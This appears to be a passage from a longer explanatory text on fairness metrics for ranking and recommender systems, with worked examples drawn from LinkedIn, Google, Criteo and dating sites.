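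Yu and Saint-Jacques (2022), in *Choosing an algorithmic fairness metric for an online marketplace*, distinguish an opportunity, such as a notification or a place on a list, from an outcome, such as an application or a reply. A platform controls the opportunities it gives but can't guarantee outcomes, because the user makes the final choice. Outcomes are often its only evidence of who was a true match, and it has no outcomes for people it never showed. *hyperFA\*IR* (2025) tests group shares instead of true positive rates because the "true labels" in ranking data are typically the underlying scores. Checking a ranking against those labels would be circular, since any list sorted by score would look perfect.

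A recommendation can be unfair to the people who see it or to the people it recommends. A job site might show women worse vacancies than it shows men, or it might rank women lower than men in the results it shows recruiters. LinkedIn therefore uses different tests for the members who view recommendations and the members it recommends, as Quiñonero-Candela, Jain and colleagues (2023) explain in *Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn*.

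### One ranking, three measures

Suppose a site ranks four men and four women for a job, and two from each group are suitable.

| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate | Man | Man | Man | Woman | Man | Woman | Woman | Woman |
| Suitable | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |

The simplest adaptation is TPR at K, the share of a group's suitable members who rank in the top K, as used in the résumé audit by Yashwant and colleagues.

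Beutel, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness in Recommendation Ranking through Pairwise Comparisons*, compare candidates two at a time. A group's pairwise accuracy is

P(a suitable member of the group ranks above an unsuitable candidate)

They calculate this separately for pairs from the same group and pairs from different groups.

Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, measure how much attention each group gets. A candidate in place j has an exposure of 1/log₂(1 + j), which is 1 in first place, 0.63 in second and 0.32 in eighth. One of their criteria requires exposure in proportion to relevance:

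average exposure of group a / average relevance of group a = average exposure of group b / average relevance of group b

Relevance here is the probability of being suitable, so it averages 0.5 for both groups.

| Measure | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| TPR in the top 4 | 50% | 50% |
| Pairwise accuracy, all pairs | 75% | 25% |
| Pairwise accuracy, same group | 50% | 50% |
| Pairwise accuracy, different groups | 100% | 0% |
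| Average exposure | 0.63 | 0.36 |
| Exposure / relevance | 1.26 | 0.72 |

The ranking satisfies equal opportunity in the top four, but every suitable man ranks above both unsuitable women, while no suitable woman ranks above any unsuitable man. Women also get 43% less exposure than equally relevant men.

Moving the woman in fourth place up to second would raise women's accuracy against the other group to 50% and shrink the exposure gap to 29%, but it wouldn't change the true positive rates in the top four. Those rates are enough for an audit only if recruiters read exactly four profiles and give each the same attention. If recruiters read five, the rates in the original ranking are 100% for men and 50% for women, so an auditor should try several values of K.

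### Pairwise accuracy in a working system

Beutel and colleagues at Google tested a large recommendation system already in use. They compared a sensitive subgroup, about 0.2% of all items, with the other items. They counted an item as a true match if the user clicked it. To avoid rewarding clickbait, they compared clicks followed by similar engagement, such as time spent on the item.

Ordinary click records would have been biased towards items the system already ranked highly. So, on a small share of requests, the researchers picked two of the retrieved items at random and showed them in second and third place, in random order. When a user clicked one, the researchers checked whether the system would have ranked it above the other.

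In pairs of items from different groups, accuracy was 35.6% higher when the user had clicked the item outside the subgroup than when they had clicked the one inside it. The system ranked subgroup items too low even when users wanted them. Over all pairs the difference was only 8.3%, because most of those pairs contained items from only one group.

The researchers then retrained the model with a penalty that grew when the model's ability to pick out the clicked item was related to that item's group. This cut the advantage in mixed pairs from 35.6% to 2.6%, partly by lowering accuracy for items outside the subgroup to roughly its level in same-group pairs. Overall engagement stayed about the same in most live experiments, but the subgroup was so small that a large effect on engagement was unlikely.

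Calibration would not have solved the problem. Suppose users click 10% of the items in one group and 8% in the other, and a model scores every item at its group's average click rate. The scores are calibrated, but every item in the first group ranks above every item in the second. In pairs with one item from each group, accuracy is 100% when the clicked item is from the first group and zero when it is from the second.

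The random pairs give no information about items that the system never retrieved, just as a record matcher's score gives none about true matches lost in blocking. They also can't be used to separate a user's interest from prejudice, because both affect which item the user clicks.

### Sharing attention

Sorting by relevance can turn a tiny difference between groups into a large one. Singh and Joachims imagine six applicants for a software job. Employers would find the three men relevant 80%, 79% and 78% of the time, and the three women 77%, 76% and 75%. Sorting puts all the men first. The women's average relevance is only 4% lower than the men's, but by the exposure formula they get 45% less exposure (the paper gives 30%).

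No fixed order of these six people gives exposure in exact proportion to relevance, so Singh and Joachims vary the order between employers. Their method calculates how likely each applicant should be to appear in each place, making the ranking as useful to employers as possible while meeting the fairness condition. It then uses those probabilities to draw an order for each employer. In a version of the example, even giving both groups equal exposure reduced the ranking's usefulness by less than 1%.

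Equal exposure is the ranking counterpart of demographic parity, and it has the same weakness of ignoring how qualified or relevant people are. If the women's relevance were only 1% to 3%, it would still put a woman in roughly every second place, whereas exposure in proportion to relevance would give the women very little.

But the proportional rule uses group averages, so a site could satisfy it by moving unsuitable women up and leaving suitable ones at the bottom. Singh and Joachims offer another constraint that is harder to meet this way. It multiplies each person's exposure by their relevance to estimate clicks, then compares each group's clicks with its average relevance.

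Several later papers question what exposure measures:

- *Fairness of Exposure in Light of Incomplete Exposure Estimation* (2022) cites evidence that visually striking items draw more attention than their position predicts.
- *Equity vs. Equality* (2026) objects that the usual definitions assume every provider gains equally from exposure. A host with one room to let and a hotel with 200 don't.
- *Unpacking Provider Exposure Unfairness* (2026) points out that two groups can have equal exposure while a few members of each take most of it.

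The relevance figures can be biased too. Singh and Joachims note that the men's three-point lead could come from 3% of employers being prejudiced, but they don't try to solve this problem.

### LinkedIn's target shares

LinkedIn has used two quite different definitions of fairness. *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi, 2019) describes the earlier one, which the company built into its search tool for recruiters. The tool finds everyone who matches a search, calculates the shares of women and men among them, and orders the results to keep about those shares at every point in the list.

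If the target share for a group is p, the group should have at least p·k of the first k places, rounded down, and at most p·k, rounded up. The tool fills the list from the top:

1. If a group would otherwise fall below its minimum, take that group's highest-scoring remaining candidate.
2. If not, take the highest-scoring remaining candidate from any group that hasn't reached its maximum.

Suppose 60% of the people who match a search are men, and every man scores higher than every woman. The tool puts men in the first two places, a woman in third, a man in fourth and a woman in fifth.

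LinkedIn tested this for three weeks in 2018 on hundreds of thousands of recruiters. A random half saw the rearranged results.

| | Ordinary ranking | Rearranged ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Searches with representative results | 33% | 95% |
| Typical share of the most under-represented gender in the top 100, relative to its target | 77% | 99% |

The second row converts the paper's logarithmic measure into percentages. Neither the number of messages recruiters sent nor the number candidates answered positively changed significantly, and LinkedIn adopted the method worldwide.

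Geyik and colleagues describe the method as a way to achieve equal opportunity, but it is better described as demographic parity among people who match the search, because they count anyone who matches as "qualified". If 600 men and 400 women match, the top 100 contains 60 men and 40 women, or 10% of each group. Suppose only 300 of those men and 300 of those women could do the job, and the tool shows only suitable people. It then finds 20% of the suitable men and 13% of the suitable women.

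Target shares can still be a sensible choice because they don't depend on recruiters' past decisions and are easy for recruiters to understand. However, the experiment doesn't show whether more women got jobs, because its business results covered messages and didn't separate women from men.

### The case for an outcome test

Yu and Saint-Jacques, who did their work at LinkedIn, start from the principle of "equal opportunity for equally qualified candidates". Despite the name, their test doesn't compare true positive rates. It asks whether people with the same score go on to have the same average outcome, whatever their group:

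E(Y | score = s, group a) = E(Y | score = s, group b)

Y is the outcome the algorithm is meant to predict. If women have better outcomes than men with the same score, the algorithm underrates women. When everyone above a threshold gets the same notification, the test compares outcomes only for people just above the threshold. In a ranking, any change in score can change a person's place, so the test compares outcomes at every score.

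They reject equalized odds because it can condemn an accurate ranking. Their version requires people with the same outcome to have the same spread of scores in every group. Take these candidates, whose scores are exactly right:

| True qualification | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group X | 4 people | 5 people | 3 people | 0.78 |
| Group O | 2 people | 1 person | 1 person | 0.75 |

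Suppose users invite everyone with a qualification of at least 0.6 and nobody else. All 16 people then have the same outcome, but group X has higher scores, so the ranking fails equalized odds. It passes the outcome test because people with equal scores have equal outcomes. A yes-or-no classifier with its threshold at 0.6 would pass both tests, since it would accept exactly the people users invite. The objection therefore applies to requiring equal scores or places among suitable people, not to every use of true positive rates.

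The same table shows why they reject precision. If each person's chance of success equals their qualification, 78% of the accepted candidates from group X and 75% of those from group O succeed on average, although both groups faced the same standard. In another of their examples, the algorithm subtracts 0.2 from group X's scores and accepts everyone who still scores at least 0.6. Members of group X then need a qualification of at least 0.8, but precision is 90% in both groups because more of group O's accepted candidates are at the very top.

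Yu and Saint-Jacques also describe an unfair ranking that fails equalized odds, although they say it passes. The algorithm scores members of group O by their true qualification, q, and members of group X by 1 − q, so it ranks the best people in X last. If half of each group has a qualification of 0.8 and half 0.2, the people who succeed have an average score of 0.68 in group O and 0.32 in group X. The ranking also fails with other mixtures of qualifications, unless everyone has the same score.

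Their broader claim is still correct, as the improved job classifier shows. It satisfies equalized odds, but if its only scores are "yes" and "no", the outcome test compares all the men and women who got a yes. Of these, 84% of the men and 67% of the women suit the job, so by this test, men faced a higher standard.

A system can also pass the outcome test with unequal true positive rates. The employer described earlier accepted 64% of suitable northerners and 90% of suitable southerners, a gap explained by infra-marginality. It passes the test because its probabilities were right and its threshold was the same for everyone. A score that leaves out useful information about one group can pass for the same reason.

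### What LinkedIn's audits found

Yu and Saint-Jacques applied the test to old versions of two algorithms. One of them, InstaJob, notified members about new vacancies. The outcome was 1 if the member applied and the recruiter paid attention, a smaller number α if the member applied but got no attention, and 0 if the member didn't apply. Among people with similar scores, including those just above the threshold, men had better outcomes than women, so by this test the algorithm was underrating men.

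The researchers then simulated a correction that kept the number of notifications for each job the same but sent more to men and members of unknown gender, and fewer to women. Predicted outcomes rose by almost 1%, but this gain comes from a model of how members would have responded, not from a live experiment. The paper doesn't report how many notifications the correction reassigned.

The second algorithm, People You May Know, suggested new contacts. Women had better outcomes than men with similar scores, so its scores underrated women. The paper gives conflicting accounts of which gender moved up after a simulated correction, so the audit shows that the scores were biased but not how the bias affected people's rankings.

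LinkedIn researchers have also extended the test to ranked lists. Roth, Saint-Jacques and Yu (2021), in *An Outcome Test of Discrimination for Ranked Lists*, show that in a fair list, swapping a higher-placed member of one group with a lower-placed member of another should not systematically improve results. Osoba, He and colleagues (2026), in *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints*, report that LinkedIn now uses a version of the test for race. It checks whether the lower of two neighbours in a list tends to have the better outcome when they belong to different groups.

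In a system that ranks members, there was no significant sign that Black, Hispanic and Native American members, taken together, ranked too low or too high in the top six places. In a system that recommends items, the quality of the results didn't differ significantly between viewers of different races.

These findings are weaker than they seem. Only about 6% of American members have told LinkedIn their race, so the company estimates everyone else's from their surnames and locations. Osoba and colleagues acknowledge that measured gaps shrink towards zero where surnames and locations are poor predictors of race. Combining three groups can also hide a problem that affects only one of them.

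The formulas behind such reports are also worth checking. Another LinkedIn measure, Equal Revocation of Opportunity, divides a group's false positives by the total number of people in the group, although the paper calls the result a false positive rate. In the original job example, it would give 6% for men and 8% for women, while the actual false positive rate is 10% for both.

### When users' prejudice counts as qualification

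The outcome test treats whatever users do as evidence of how qualified a candidate is. Suppose InstaJob notifies 100 men and 100 women just above the threshold. They are equally able, and 20 from each group apply. Recruiters pay attention to ten of the men's applications but only five of the women's. LinkedIn keeps α secret, but if it is 0.2, the average outcomes are

men: (10 × 1 + 10 × 0.2) / 100 = 0.12

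women: (5 × 1 + 15 × 0.2) / 100 = 0.08

The algorithm would appear to overrate women under the test, and correcting it would mean sending them fewer notifications. Women who could do the job would then lose the chance to apply early because other women had met prejudiced recruiters.

The result also depends heavily on the objective. If α were 0.8, the averages would be 0.18 and 0.17, and the apparent bias would nearly disappear. By choosing α, LinkedIn decides how much recruiters' reactions count. Yu and Saint-Jacques test each algorithm only against the objective it was given and leave the fairness of that objective for later work.

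They anticipate the complaint about prejudice and argue that an audit of an algorithm should measure only the bias that the algorithm adds, because human bias needs other remedies. Sending a woman another notification won't make a recruiter less prejudiced or stop the woman from underestimating herself. The site could instead tell her that she is among the top 10% of applicants. For recruiters, it could make experience and education more prominent and names and photographs less noticeable.

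Those remedies are worth trying, and separating the two sources of bias helps a company find the right one. But the proposed correction adjusts the scores to fit recruiters' behaviour, so a prejudice the company meant to deal with elsewhere also reduces the number of women it notifies. Before correcting the scores, LinkedIn could ask independent experts to judge a sample of the men and women near the threshold. If the men really were better suited to the jobs, the correction would be justified.

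Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues describe how LinkedIn divided its fairness work in 2023. When places are scarce, its algorithms must by default give equally qualified people similar scores, and the company checks this using outcomes. Efforts to change who benefits, such as reordering results to match group shares, belong to a separate "product equity" strategy. They accept that equal treatment in this sense may only preserve the status quo and call it a conscious choice. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much the product equity strategy achieves, which their paper leaves for future work.

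### Who gets to see a job advertisement

A ranking can be fair to everyone it ranks and still miss people whom an earlier step excluded. In *Fair Job*, Vladimirova, Diemert and Pavone (2024) released a data set from the advertising company Criteo that shows this problem. It contains about 1.07 million job advertisements that Criteo showed to users over five months, of which users clicked 0.7%.

Criteo doesn't know users' genders, so the researchers guessed them from whether people mostly looked at products for women or for men. By this measure, women made up 53.6% of the company's advertising audience but 39.2% of the people it selected for the job campaign. A woman in the audience was about 56% as likely as a man to be selected.

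Suppose the campaign takes in 10% of suitable men and 5.6% of suitable women, then shows the right job to 80% of those it took in from each group. An audit of only the people in the campaign would find equal true positive rates. Among all suitable people, however, the system reaches 8% of men and 4.5% of women.

Senior jobs also made up a smaller share of the advertisements shown to women, 64% compared with 69% for men. Women clicked on advertisements for senior jobs slightly more often than men did (0.76% against 0.72%), so a lack of interest doesn't explain the difference. These figures come from a sample that Criteo altered to protect business secrets. They also rely on guesses about gender, so they may not match its real campaigns.

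Vladimirova and colleagues reject equal opportunity for job advertising because they think it preserves existing bias, and they measure demographic parity for senior jobs instead. They give almost no argument for this, but there is a good one. If the true label is a click, equal opportunity doesn't cover women who have learned to ignore advertisements for management jobs or women who never entered the campaign. A better label would answer the first objection, and a count that includes women outside the campaign would answer the second. An advertiser that has neither is probably right to compare how often it shows senior jobs to women and men.

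### When both people must agree

On a dating site, a true match usually requires two people to be interested in each other. If the site pairs women with men, every true match contains one woman and one man. The true match rate is therefore always the same for both genders, so comparing it is useless as a test of fairness.

Men and women can have the same true match rate but different chances of finding anyone. Suppose 50 women each have two true matches, and 100 men each have one. The site finds 80 of the 100 matches, so the true match rate is 80% for both groups. It finds both matches for 30 of the women and one match for each of the other 20. Every woman then has at least one match, but 20 men have none. The site should therefore also compare the share of people in each group who get at least one match.

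True match rates can differ by race or disability, and the site should calculate them for each combination of groups, as in the mentoring example. One-sided measures such as exposure aren't enough, because a site could show a group's profiles often but mostly to people who will never reply.

Prejudice is harder to handle on dating sites than in hiring. An employer has no right to prefer one race, but people may choose their partners for any reason, and a site can hardly count a couple as a true match if one of them isn't interested. The site can avoid adding to the prejudice by learning each user's preferences from that user's own choices. If it predicts from the average user that a particular woman won't like Black men, it may hide men she would have liked, and she will never get to show that the prediction was wrong. Showing everyone a few random profiles would reveal how often this happens.

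Job matching is also reciprocal, since a vacancy suits a candidate only if the candidate wants the job and the employer would want the candidate. A site that counts only hires as true matches combines the candidate's choice and the employer's choice in one measure. It can learn more by recording separately whether the candidate was interested, whether the employer was interested, and whether the candidate could do the job.

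### Which definition for which decision

Recent research compares definitions by their price as well as their meaning. *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings* (2026) defines the price of a fairness rule as what the decision maker loses by following it, stated as a difference or a ratio. In the credit-score study described earlier, the price was about 7% of maximum profit for equal opportunity and 30% for demographic parity. But a price measured in the decision maker's own terms leaves out the gain to people who would otherwise have missed out. *Unpacking Provider Exposure Unfairness* warns that comparisons using a single measure can't show whether the method that looks fairest would still look fairest under a different setting. The choice of definition should therefore depend on the decision being made.

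| Decision | What to compare | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Whom to alert about a vacancy | True positive rates, counted from the first step | Alerts are cheap, so the site can help one group without taking from another |
| Whom to put on a recruiter's first page | TPR in the top K, job by job | Few recruiters look further |
| How to order a long feed | Pairwise accuracy between groups | Every place matters, and random pairs provide fair evidence |
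| How to share customers among sellers or hosts | Exposure in proportion to relevance | Attention largely determines income |
| Whether a score underrates a group | Average outcomes at the same score | The question is whether everyone faces the same standard |
| Whom to show when past judgements are biased | Group shares among people who meet the basic requirements | It doesn't depend on those judgements |
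| How well to serve users of the site | A minimum quality of results for every group | Good results for one user take nothing from another |

The first four comparisons need a label or relevance estimate that reflects suitability or genuine interest, and the fifth needs outcomes that prejudice hasn't distorted. A bank that knows who repaid can learn a lot from an outcome test if it offered everyone the same terms, but a job site that knows only which candidates recruiters noticed can learn much less.

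A minimum can also replace equality in the first two rows. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) describes requiring either the same true positive rate for every group or at least a chosen rate for each. A minimum is the better choice for alerts, for the reasons given against levelling down. The case for equal rates is stronger on a recruiter's first page, where places are scarce.
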